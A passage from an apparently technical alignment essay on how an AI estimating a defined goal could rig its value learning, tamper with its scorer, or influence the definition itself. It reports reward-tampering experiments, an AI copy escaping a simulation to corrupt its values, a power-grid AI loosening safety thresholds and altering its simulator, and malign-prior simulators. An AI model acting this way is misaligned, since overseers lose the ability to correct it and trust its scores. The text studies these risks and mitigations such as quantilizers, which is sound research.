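The stopping rule has raised the average from 0.5 to 0.61 without giving the AI any more information about the plan. The last column uses Bayes' rule instead, which here gives (number of yeses + 1) / (number asked + 2). Its average is 0.5 under any stopping rule, because a Bayesian reasoner that expected evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction should already have moved them.

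An AI with a mathematically defined goal has the same choice about its calculations. It could simulate more deliberations about the hospital plan, or look for arguments for the plan before arguments against it, and stop when the estimate is high. Since no real AI can be perfectly Bayesian about D, some calculations may predictably raise its estimates. An AI that wants high estimates has a reason to run only those calculations, while one that aims at D has a reason to correct for their effect, as long as it notices it.

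### A learning process the agent can't steer

Armstrong and colleagues give two conditions for a safe learning process. They call a process unriggable if the reward function the agent expects to learn is the same however it acts. In symbols, the weighted average

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

has to be the same function for every π, at every stage of the agent's history. The child's process fails this test, because asking the mother gives the banker's function and asking the father gives the doctor's. A riggable process has a surprising defect. It either already leads the best agent to accept a certain loss by every reward function it might learn, or would do so after a suitable relabelling of the functions.

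An agent can have reason to tamper even with an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up with the reward function that favours white is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

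The stronger condition, which rules this out, is that the process is uninfluenceable. If μ stands for a possible world, the process must satisfy

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

In each possible world, it is fixed which reward functions are right, or how likely each one is. The agent's actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they can't change what is right in that world. For example, if the child knew that the parents agreed with each other but not what they thought, asking either one would reveal the answer without changing it.

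Armstrong had stated a closely related condition in 2015 and called it conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u, action a and fact f, it requires

E[P(u is correct | f, a)] = P(u is correct | f)

The fact f matters in the chess case. Once we know that the coin gives the agent white, reversing the rule is certain to change the agent's reward function, which violates the condition.

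Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent pursue what it would have learned under some fixed way of acting. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will write and put in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it is told instead to maximize the function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own does not change its goal.

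A definition like Christiano's has the advantage of fixing D before the AI starts. An AI that treats its network's output as evidence about D gains nothing from corrupting the network. (Whether the AI's reasoning could affect what the definition specifies is a separate question.) But fixing D isn't enough, because the condition applies to the whole learning process. If the AI instead follows the output of a network that its designers retrain on new labels, it can influence D̂ through the labels, even though it can't influence D.

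Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify as it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking someone. If they want to be able to fix their mistakes later, they have to accept a process the agent might steer.

### Paying the agent not to care

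Armstrong also proposed a design that accepts changes to its utility function without wanting them. When people switch the agent from function u to function v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails) + C

where C collects the constants from earlier switches. Suppose the AI expects to score 0.9 by its present network if it blocks a retraining run, and 0.7 by the new network if it allows it. After the run, it scores outcomes with the new network and adds 0.2, so it expects 0.9 in either case. The added constant doesn't affect how it ranks plans. Before the switch it behaves like an agent that cares only about u, and afterwards like one that cares only about v.

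Such an agent has no reason to choose an easier panel, but it also has no reason to keep the retraining system working. It would give up anything it might value after the switch for a tiny gain before it. The hospital AI, for example, might carry out the reorganization the day before the engineers install a network that detects the flaw.

Agents can also change the people who supply the labels. Hibbard's remedy, which compares people's values before and after an action, needs a rule for changes that go up and down over time. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) lists three. The strictest gives an action no value if it makes people easier to please at any later date. Another uses the average change, and the third gives more weight to later changes. An action that raises people's standards by 0.3 in the first year and lowers them by 0.2 in the second passes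 the average test but fails the other two.

### Whether training produces agents that want reward

These results concern agents whose designers specified what the agents maximize. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to applying the results to networks trained by reinforcement learning. In the methods he considers, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. Nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning implies that the network must enjoy or want this signal, though the word "reward" suggests it.

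Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. At the time, the robot's network is presumably processing information about rubbish, so the button strengthens its tendency to find and pick up rubbish. Later the robot may learn that the button causes these changes. It could then press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it should, because training never strengthened any thoughts about the button. If the robot cares about tidying, it can also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and that it would then leave the rubbish where it is. This is the same reasoning as the realistic agent's, except that nobody wrote down the robot's goal.

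Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a training maze is the only red object, training also selects for agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people want many other things.

Turner's point about definitions seems right. Building a planner around the formula Σ P(h | a) × f_h(h) produces a reward maximizer, but training a network with rewards from f does not necessarily produce one. Turner's prediction about what training will produce is less certain. Another reader objected that a simple training method can produce a network that plans internally, and that this inner planner might optimize reward.

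Turner made a similar objection in a discussion with Demski about wireheading, where an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Turner thought that skilful training on human feedback could put good values into a network directly. Demski replied that feedback can't penalize a model for pursuing the feedback process itself.

Trainers can correct most unwanted motives by finding a case where the motive leads to bad behaviour and giving that behaviour a low score. If a robot has come to like red objects, they can put one in the wrong part of a maze and give the robot a low score for going to it. But a model that pursues high scores will do whatever the trainers score highly in each new case. Scoring good behaviour highly therefore leaves its motive in place, and training strengthens the motive if they score bad behaviour highly by mistake.

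*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches a similar conclusion about an idealized agent that learns its goal from observations. If people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because every reward that fits the intended goal also fits the goal of having the reward sent.

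Demski's argument shows that more feedback won't stop a network from pursuing its feedback, but not that a network will start to do so. Turner's argument is about whether it will start. He has since become less confident in that argument, partly because language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur early enough for training to strengthen them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimizer by itself.

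If a network already cared about D when reinforcement learning began, it would have a reason to protect that aim, as Turner's robot does.

### Models that alter their own scores

There is some evidence that trained models interfere with their own scoring, though less than one might expect from the term "reward hacking". Turner points out that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. Usually, a model finds an unintended way to pass a test, such as writing down the expected answers without solving the problem. This is like finding a plan that the estimator overrates. The other kind, tampering, would mean changing the test or the score.

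In an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this in favour of his view, since a model that wanted reward above all should have done it far more often. But the rate was not zero, and it could be higher in a model that had more opportunities to practise during training.

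Training more clearly increased the behaviour in the small Llama model that learned to inflate the grades for its own summaries. A model can prioritise satisfying its grader without trying to change it, so Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3 are not evidence of tampering.

In all these cases, the scoring happened outside whatever process the model used to choose its actions. Anthropic's reward function was code in the model's environment, and the Llama model's grades were text that a training program converted into reward. None of the experiments let a model edit an estimator it was using to compare plans, so they don't test the difference between f_h and f₀. A closer test would give two agents write access to the network that rates their plans. One agent would score each future with the network it expected to have by then, and the other would use a saved copy of its current network.

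## Whether the agent can influence what the definition says

An AI that treats D as a fixed fact gains nothing by tampering with its estimator. But D's output may itself depend on the AI, because the computation that D describes may contain a copy or prediction of the AI. In Christiano's definition, for example, the people inside the computation can watch a simulation of the AI. A perfect simulation makes the same choice as the AI, just as two calculators running the same program give the same answer to the same sum without being connected. If that choice sways the people inside, the AI's choice is correlated with D's output.

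### A copy of the AI inside the definition

In 2017 Demski described how an AI could influence the definition of its own values. In the scenario, the AI's values are defined as whatever an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. The AI can't run the society, so it reasons about what the society would conclude. The society works out that it is a thought experiment meant to guide real-world decisions, and it simulates the real world to learn what those decisions involve. That simulation contains an exact copy of the AI. Demski supposes, for the sake of argument, that the copy can break out of the simulation and take over the deliberation. It could then make the society's values as easy to satisfy as possible.

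This would tempt the AI only because it is logically uncertain about D. If it knew D's output, it would learn nothing new about D from its choice. Because it doesn't know the output, it can treat its choice as evidence about it, and whether it should do so depends on its decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, so it counts everything correlated with the act, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause.

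Suppose the AI expects 0.66 from reorganizing the hospitals. It could instead probe its surroundings for a way out of a simulation, which in the real world would waste resources and leave it with a plan worth 0.5. It thinks there is a 40% chance that the society has a copy of it that could escape this way and make D equal 1 for everything.

An evidential agent reasons that its copy will make the same choice it does. Probing is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, so it probes. A causal agent reasons that nothing it does in the real world affects whether the copy takes over. Every plan scores 1 if the copy takes over; otherwise, reorganizing the hospitals scores 0.66 and probing scores 0.5. The causal agent therefore reorganizes the hospitals, however likely it thinks a takeover is.

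An exact copy has the same evidence as the original, so the AI can't be sure which one it is. If it is the copy, probing would cause D to rise from 0.66 to 1. Assuming its twin behaves, a causal agent would also probe if it thought there was more than a 32% chance that it was a copy that could escape.

Demski proposed that the AI should ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of D, and act as if it could influence only the real world. This rule covers both cases. The copy runs the same program, so it also plans as if it were outside the thought experiment and leaves the society alone. The society can then build as many copies as it likes. Demski also considered relying on the society not to build any, but he didn't want the AI's safety to depend on what people in a thought experiment decide.

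The rule resembles a condition Armstrong called conservation of expected ethics, under which an agent's action can't change how likely it expects each utility function to be correct. Armstrong thinks the problem of manipulated values can be fully solved for agents that keep a probability distribution over utility functions. The evidential agent above keeps such a distribution but breaks the condition, because it thinks an easy D is more likely if it probes.

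### What ignoring the influence would cost

Demski recognized that his rule was a form of indifference, like Armstrong's designs for agents that don't care whether people change their goals. He was wary of such designs because they require an agent to disregard a motive it still has. By contrast, switching from a reward maximizer to an observation-utility agent entirely removes the motive to edit the estimator, and he knew of no equivalent switch for this problem.

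The agent may also drop the rule when it improves itself. An agent that ignores its influence on D has no special reason to build a successor that does the same. It would object to a successor that wasted time probing for simulations, but it wouldn't object to the corruption of D. If an evidential successor were much better at running hospitals, the agent might well build it.

Ignoring correlations also leads to worse results in other settings. Suppose two copies of an AI can each keep $1 or give the other $3. Both will make the same choice, so they get $3 each if they take the correlation into account and only $1 each if they ignore it. An AI could apply Demski's rule to D alone and count correlations everywhere else, but it would have to distinguish its influence on D from its influence on other things.

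Under Christiano's definition, the AI affects the definition's output only through the people who watch the simulation. An AI that ignored all such influence would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

The 2025 essay *Legitimate Deliberation* suggests a more selective rule, though it is mainly about an AI's trust in its own future beliefs. The AI would learn which ways of reaching a conclusion deserve trust, and it would disbelieve conclusions reached in other ways, such as by manipulating people or seizing control of their feedback. It would therefore disregard a verdict the society reached after a takeover but accept one the society reached by watching the AI work. According to the essay, legitimacy is probably about as complicated as human values, so the AI would have to keep learning about it in collaboration with people. One commenter replies that people's notions of legitimacy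 conflict, and that slightly different versions could lead to quite different conclusions.

### Keeping the AI out of the deliberation

Readers of Christiano's essay argued about this in 2012. One worried that the AI might use "acausal control", meaning influence through correlation alone, to make the hypothetical human output a definition that was easy to maximize. After further thought, this reader considered this possibility a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

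Another reader replied that the AI can't control a process that takes no input from it, so the deliberation should take none and output its result blindly. The reader added that the people inside shouldn't run the AI, for the same reason they shouldn't run any other dangerous program, so the worry adds no new problem. On this view, the AI should control how well the world scores but have no control over the researchers who decide what scores well.

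The first reader accepted that running the AI inside was an ordinary safety risk, but doubted that the people inside would respect the boundary. They might find it useful to simulate parts of the AI, or to reason about what it would do under various definitions, once they understood enough to do so safely. Christiano did want the people inside to be free to simulate the AI, so that they could control its behaviour in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent.

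The reply gives good advice to the people inside, but designers can't enforce it without limiting what those people may compute. Sealing off the computation isn't enough, because the people could predict the AI by reasoning alone, and an accurate prediction is as good as a copy for this purpose. One reader described Christiano's proposal as a trade in which the people inside control the number, which is all the AI cares about, and the AI has power over our world, which the people care about. If that is right, the AI could try to bargain for a higher number while offering less in return.

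For this to cause trouble, the computation must contain a copy or an accurate prediction of the AI, the AI must give weight to the correlation or suspect that it is the copy, and the copy must be able to change the verdict. Demski assumes the last condition. That is doubtful, because people with unlimited computers could pause the copy, inspect it and erase it, and they could think for thousands of years before running it. A prediction can't break out, though it could still influence people who choose to bargain. If the copy did take over, it would corrupt D itself, and the error would be part of D − V. If the AI only wrongly believed that a takeover would work, it would waste time probing because of an error in its estimate.

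### Programs with inhabitants

Even if D contains no trace of the AI, other agents might influence the AI's estimate of D. This worry arises with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L), a weighting called the universal prior. It discards programs that contradict the data and uses the rest to predict what comes next. No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, but theorists often use it as a model of an ideal learner.

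Some short programs describe entire universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of those. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the concern that these beings could care about what happens elsewhere and try to affect it by influencing what their program outputs. They would then influence the decisions of anyone who used the universal prior.

Christiano developed this argument in stages. The abstract of *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) warns that the simplest description of a person's behaviour may turn out to describe the whole universe, and so isolate nothing about the person. If a far more powerful agent were simulating the person, a simplicity rule might also pick out the simulator instead. In the 2012 discussion, he worried that an AI that assumed its environment was drawn from the universal prior might conclude that it was in a simulation run by someone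 with perverse motives. He expected this problem to be avoidable with a proper version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy as if it had not yet seen any evidence.

By 2016 he thought that programs with such inhabitants probably made up the largest part of the prior wherever someone used it for an important decision. His argument compares two programs that produce the same data. One simulates our universe and reads off the data at the right place. The other simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants decide to imitate the data. They choose what to imitate at random, giving more weight to data that will feed into important decisions. The table gives invented lengths in bits.

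| What has to be specified | Our universe, read directly | Another universe, whose inhabitants imitate the data |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants who want to influence predictions | 0 | 30 |
| The laws of our universe | 100 | 100 |
| Which data in our universe | 200 | 120 |
| Total | 300 | 250 |

The first program has to pick out one sensor from everything in the universe, including the insides of stars. The inhabitants of the other universe ignore nearly all of this because nobody bases decisions on it, which saves 80 bits in this example. Christiano thought that inhabitants who attempt this might plausibly have a weight above one in a billion, which corresponds to 30 bits. On these figures, the second program gets 2^50 (about 10^15) times the weight of the first. The argument works only if the number of bits saved exceeds the number needed to specify the inhabitants.

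Lack of interest among the inhabitants would make little difference. Christiano points out in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that a civilization with only a 1% probability of making the attempt loses 7 bits.

The inhabitants would gain influence by predicting accurately until something important was at stake, and then predicting whatever suited them. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a case close to estimating D, in which people use an inductor to predict what someone in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year, so they can have the answer early. In the hospital example, a program with inhabitants could match every deliberation in the training data and then return a high million-year verdict for a plan the inhabitants liked.

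### Whether the inhabitants could steer the output

In his response to Christiano, Michael Cohen argues that the inhabitants have no idea how to affect their program's output. The rules by which a program writes its output are separate from the rules that run its universe, so the inhabitants can't learn them by observation. In his example, a small program has 80 output instructions, each with three possible settings, and all 3^80 combinations look equally likely to the inhabitants, so intelligence doesn't help them guess. He adds that a single false prediction would eliminate the program, and that most inhabitants would rather their universe kept running.

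Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't need to know the output rule. They only need to do better than an ordinary camera, whose recording is also a program's output only under a very particular rule. A determined civilization could write the same message in many places at once, such as the arrangement of giant clumps of matter and the highest-energy events in its universe. Many more of the possible rules might read one of those copies than would read any given camera. This answers the claim that the inhabitants are helpless, but it doesn't establish that they would do better than the camera, since nobody has calculated how much weight either kind of rule gets.

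The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Beings inside a computable universe can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it, so they can't understand it well enough to steer it, even though they can influence it. At best they can study people who use some practical approximation. They can understand that method but have no influence on it, because it would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that has to evolve a civilization before it outputs anything useful is extremely slow.

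A commenter answers that people often influence processes they can't reproduce. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. That seems right, but the inhabitants would still need good guesses about decisions in a universe they can't observe, and their program would run no faster.

### How much protection data gives

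Solomonoff induction's total error, measured in bits, can't exceed the length of the shortest program that predicts the data correctly. If that program has 300 bits, the inductor can give the truth a probability of one in a thousand at most about 30 times, since each of these mistakes adds about 10 bits of error. In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth concludes that inhabitants can't keep any long-term influence over a computable world, because enough data will always expose them.

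Wentworth also points out that the guarantee doesn't cover a world whose behaviour depends on the inductor's own predictions. An AI's predictions affect what it does and therefore what it sees next, so he thinks the danger probably carries over to realistic uses, though it depends on the environment as well as the prior.

Data gives even less protection to an AI that estimates D. Thirty mistakes could be enough for inhabitants who choose when to make them. More importantly, a program loses no weight for a false prediction about a million-year verdict, because nobody will ever observe the true verdict.

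### Whether the argument applies to real AI systems

A real AI can't use the universal prior, so the argument matters in practice only if something similar holds for the methods it does use. Kosoy, in another review of Xu's essay, thinks it does. Kosoy says the argument requires three things of an agent: a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power to work out what civilizations in other simple universes would do, and hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. An agent with such hypotheses looks for an explanation of why it sees the world from its particular position. "Somebody is simulating me because my decisions matter" is a good explanation for a powerful AI, but not for someone with little influence, such as a milkmaid. Kosoy expects any powerful agent to prefer simple explanations, and would remove the danger by changing the form of the hypotheses.

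Another reader found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument about other universes, and suggested that an AI should stop and ask people when its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped for every small conflict would never act, and that if it tolerated small conflicts, it would still favor the simulation hypotheses because they would look overwhelmingly more likely.

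Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also holds that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the argument. Any AI that believes others have good reason to simulate its situation may conclude it is probably in a simulation. That would make the argument more general, but it also means the AI needs grounds for believing the simulators exist.

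Cole Wyeth used to think that the universal prior was the correct way to reason, so if it gave substantial weight to simulators, people should too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he partly gives up this view. People know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer. It therefore gives too much weight to hypotheses that explain why its data come from a predictor. Wyeth still sees many obstacles to the malign prior argument. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain beings who care about universes they can never visit. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

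Decision theory may offer some defence. An updateless agent with a known goal can act as if it were outside any simulation, because its choices matter far more outside one. But a commenter on Christiano's 2016 argument objected that this doesn't help an agent that still has to learn its goal, since simulators could surround it with imitation people who have the wrong values. Christiano agreed that something like the universal prior plays a part in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function.

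An AI with a written definition is partly protected from manipulation by simulators. The formula for D is the same whether or not the AI is in a simulation, so simulators can't replace its goal. But the AI learns how the person in D would think partly by observing people, and it could draw the wrong conclusions from simulated imitations of them.

QACI's definition is also open to influence, because its formula gives more weight to simpler hypotheses about the universe. If simulations that contain the user's files had most of the weight, they would help determine D, and even a perfect estimate of D would include their influence. Leake and Persson's penalty on running time counters this, because a program that has to evolve a civilization before it reaches the files needs many more steps than one that simulates our universe directly.

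## Acting on an estimate without pushing it to extremes

Errors in D̂ do the most damage when an AI searches hard for the plan with the highest estimate. Designers can therefore limit the damage by changing how the AI uses its estimates, without removing the errors. They can also rewrite D so that it is easier to estimate.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It ranks the plans that a trusted source would suggest by their estimated value, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. The source might be a model of the plans that hospital managers tend to propose. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer could draw 10,000 plans from the source, keep the 100 with the highest estimates, and carry out one at random. With q = 1, it imitates the source.

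Let p(a) be the probability that the source suggests plan a, and let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which can't be negative. The top plans have a total probability of q under the source, so the quantilizer has to multiply their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. It therefore chooses any plan a with a probability P(a) of at most p(a)/q, and so

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

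The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. For an AI that estimates D, harm can mean the amount by which the network overrates a plan. If the network overrates the source's plans by 0.001 on average (counting underrated plans as zero), it overrates the plans a 0.01-quantilizer chooses by at most 0.1 on average.

Suppose one in every 100,000 of the source's plans is a disaster, with D = 0 but a network estimate of 1. The estimates for all the other plans are accurate and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

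| q | Average value if the plan is sound | Chance of a disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 1 in 100 | 0.83 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 1 in 10 | 0.81 |
| 0.00001 | none are sound | certain | 0 |

An AI that took the top plan out of a million would almost certainly choose a disaster, since a million plans would include about ten disasters. The 0.01-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 1% of plans, gets most of the available improvement with a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster.

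An agent that knows only that its source does little harm on average can't get a better guarantee. If it chose some plan more than 1/q times as often as the source does, all of the source's harm might come from that plan. Within that limit, it gets the highest estimate by choosing the top-rated plans as often as it can. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, more than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

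The same comment describes a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to draw N plans and take the best. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the N drawn, and the chance of that is at most N × p(a), so taking the best of 100 also multiplies the expected harm by at most 100.

### What a quantilizer needs from its source

A quantilizer protects against errors that are rare among the plans it draws from but does little about common ones. Hospital managers often miss flaws in their plans, and a quantilizer that draws from those plans won't filter out the flawed ones. If 40% of the plans have a hidden flaw that makes the network overrate them by 0.6, the average overrating is 0.24. The bound on the expected overrating of the quantilizer's choice is that average divided by q. For q = 0.01 the bound is 24, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

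*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the favourable case to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random choice is very likely safe. It then raises the question of how to estimate the expected error and decide how much risk to accept. For an agent that can settle in any state, when a fraction x of the states display a false reward, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proposes choosing at random among states with a displayed reward of at least 1 − √x. If one state in 10,000 is corrupt, the threshold is 0.99. Provided that at least 1% of states reach it, at most 1% of the candidates are corrupt, and the average true reward is at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. But the designers have to know x, and nobody can count the plans whose million-year verdicts the network gets badly wrong.

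A weak search may also find nothing worth doing. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an essay inspired by Christiano's definition, considers a search through possible futures for the one that looks best to an inspector. Among a thousand random futures, there is unlikely to be one that is bad but irresistibly attractive. There is also unlikely to be a good one, and the essay guesses that finding one would take at least a trillion. Its suggestion is to improve the source. If people pick 25 yes-or-no decisions that they think matter, the combinations give only about 33 million futures, and these are far more likely to include an acceptable one than 33 million random futures would be. (None of the decisions can be to switch on another AI that optimizes for looking good.)

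The bound covers only a single choice. A 0.01-quantilizer that makes a fresh choice on each of three days could make a harmful combination of plans up to a million (100³) times as likely as the source would. Even very mild selection can add up over many choices. Suppose that an AI buys or sells one share every minute, its source picks each half the time, and another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the record as a program. A million trades could spell out a dangerous program, even though the AI never more than doubled the probability of any one trade. The AI could avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans for everything it will ever do. But then a single selection from the top 1% has to improve all of its decisions, and most of them will be hardly better than the source's.

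*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. The source's large harms and benefits may then cancel out, while the quantilizer multiplies the harms and loses some of the benefits. But a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its decisions to a maximizer if the source would hardly ever do so. An agent that aimed only for a good enough score might well build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach such a score.

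Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization has the best available guarantee if plans can be much worse than their estimates but only slightly better. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitating the source has any guarantee. If plans can't be much worse than their estimates, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating.

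Carey also ran tests in three simulated games, using recordings of human play as the source and a misleading score as the estimate. In one game, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three games. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game of the three where Taylor's guarantee applied. The pinball agents learned from 380 recorded games, and the top 1% of those is about four, so there may have been too little data to imitate well.

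Sampling plans and sorting them works if q is 0.01, but if q is one in a billion, the AI needs more than a billion samples. Training a network to produce plans from the top fraction q directly would be more efficient, but Forethought, a research organisation, still describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem in a newsletter discussion.

### Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

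Developers of language models more often use a penalty. The AI chooses a distribution P over plans to maximize

λ × (average estimate under P) − KL(P ‖ p)

where p is again the trusted source and λ sets how strongly the AI optimizes. The solution gives each plan a probability proportional to p(a) × e^(λD̂(a)), so good ratings make a plan more likely by degrees, with no sharp cut-off.

If estimates are on a scale from 0 to 1, this also limits how much more often than the source the AI can choose any plan. But for the same limit, it raises the average estimate less than a quantilizer does. In the example with rare disasters, suppose that developers set λ to about 10, so that a plan rated 1 becomes 100 times as likely. The chance of a disaster is then one in a thousand, the same as for the 0.01-quantilizer, but the average estimate rises from 0.50 to only 0.60, compared with the quantilizer's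 0.77. If estimates have no upper limit, this method may give no protection, as Kwa and colleagues showed for heavy-tailed errors.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical case for limiting optimization in this way. They study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed reward function that scores outcomes. Under their assumptions, the result is catastrophic unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. That amount is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent must be given before one of them is achievable. In their example, an AI that runs a power grid gets a high score for having few outages, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator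 that would have revealed the danger.

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers supply, some reward function and some value of λ let the agent do better than the best policy that uses no information. This result is encouraging but weak, because the proof gives no method for finding that λ, and the improvement could be tiny. Their catastrophe theorem also relies on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others. They relax it only by allowing groups of outcomes that share the same value. An estimator of D can generalize much more than that, though perhaps not as far as a million-year verdict.

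A different penalty gives a stronger guarantee. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure departure from the source by the average of P(a)/p(a) over the plans the AI chooses, which they call coverage, C. For a 0.01-quantilizer, C is 100. Let ε be the estimator's typical error (the root mean square) on plans from the source. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

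Σ P(a) |D̂(a) − D(a)| ≤ √C × ε

With ε = 0.02 and C = 100, the average error on the chosen plans is at most 0.2, whereas a bound based only on the average size of the errors could be as high as 2. The bound based on squared errors is tighter here because a small ε rules out errors that are both large and fairly common.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee results closer than about √C × ε/4 to those of an ideal policy with coverage C. Best-of-N can't reach this limit in general, and its worst-case error grows with √N. Their own algorithm matches the limit up to a constant factor. It chooses plans with probability p(a) × max(0, (D̂(a) − t)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty and t makes the probabilities add up to 1. A plan's weight therefore rises linearly with its rating, whereas under the KL penalty it rises exponentially. The guarantee holds for any number of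 sampled plans above a certain minimum. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while that of the new algorithm did not fall.

To set β properly, designers need to know ε and C. For mathematics, they can measure ε by looking up the answers. For D, they would need million-year verdicts on a sample of the source's plans, which they can't get, so they would have to guess ε.

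### Acting on a lower bound

All these penalties treat a departure from the source as equally suspect whether or not the estimator is likely to be wrong about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative, because it rules out plans that are unusual and really are better. They prefer a form of pessimism that lowers each option's rating according to how uncertain that particular rating is:

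cautious rating = D̂(a) − w × uncertainty(a)

The hospital plan, for example, has an expected value of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The clinics are worth 0.6 for certain, so an AI that subtracts more than about a fifth of a standard deviation from a plan's expected value will open the clinics.

Yu and colleagues measured uncertainty by how unfamiliar an answer is. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it has seen, so the size of its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. They trained it only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then let a language model choose among 512 of its own answers on three tests.

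| Test | Chosen by rating | Rating minus unfamiliarity | Chosen by familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, other reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Caution helped on every test, but on the two unfamiliar ones, the AI did best by ignoring the reward model and giving its most typical answer. Caution may therefore work partly by returning the AI to imitation, which would be safe but would remove much of the reason for having an estimator. Yu and colleagues also prove, under assumptions they acknowledge are strong, that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified linear model and that its advantage grows at least as fast as √(log N).

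Checking for unfamiliarity would not flag the hospital plan, because its text is ordinary and the network's training data includes many short deliberations about similar plans. The data includes no deliberation of forty thousand years, but that gap applies equally to every plan. An AI would need some other reason, such as a record of long deliberations overturning short ones, to suspect this plan more than the clinics.

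Yudkowsky's warning that an extremely cautious AI may never act applies especially to D. Somebody can always imagine a flaw that takes forty thousand years to notice, so a lower bound that allowed for all such flaws would be close to 0 for every option, including doing nothing. The AI would then have no grounds for choosing.

One option is for the AI to compare plans and ignore doubts that affect them equally. For example, the simulated person might conclude that hospitals and clinics are both a mistake, but that possibility gives no reason to prefer either. But the AI then needs beliefs about how the errors in its estimates of different plans are related, and a search can find mistakes in those beliefs too.

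Yudkowsky foresaw the temptation to switch off the caution in cases that look safe. Doing so could easily go wrong. Suppose programmers exempt any plan that costs less than a million dollars from the penalty. A search for high estimates could then produce a thousand such plans that together reorganize every hospital in the country. Each plan would be exempt, so the penalty would never apply to their combined effect.

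### Checking the leading plans and postponing the rest

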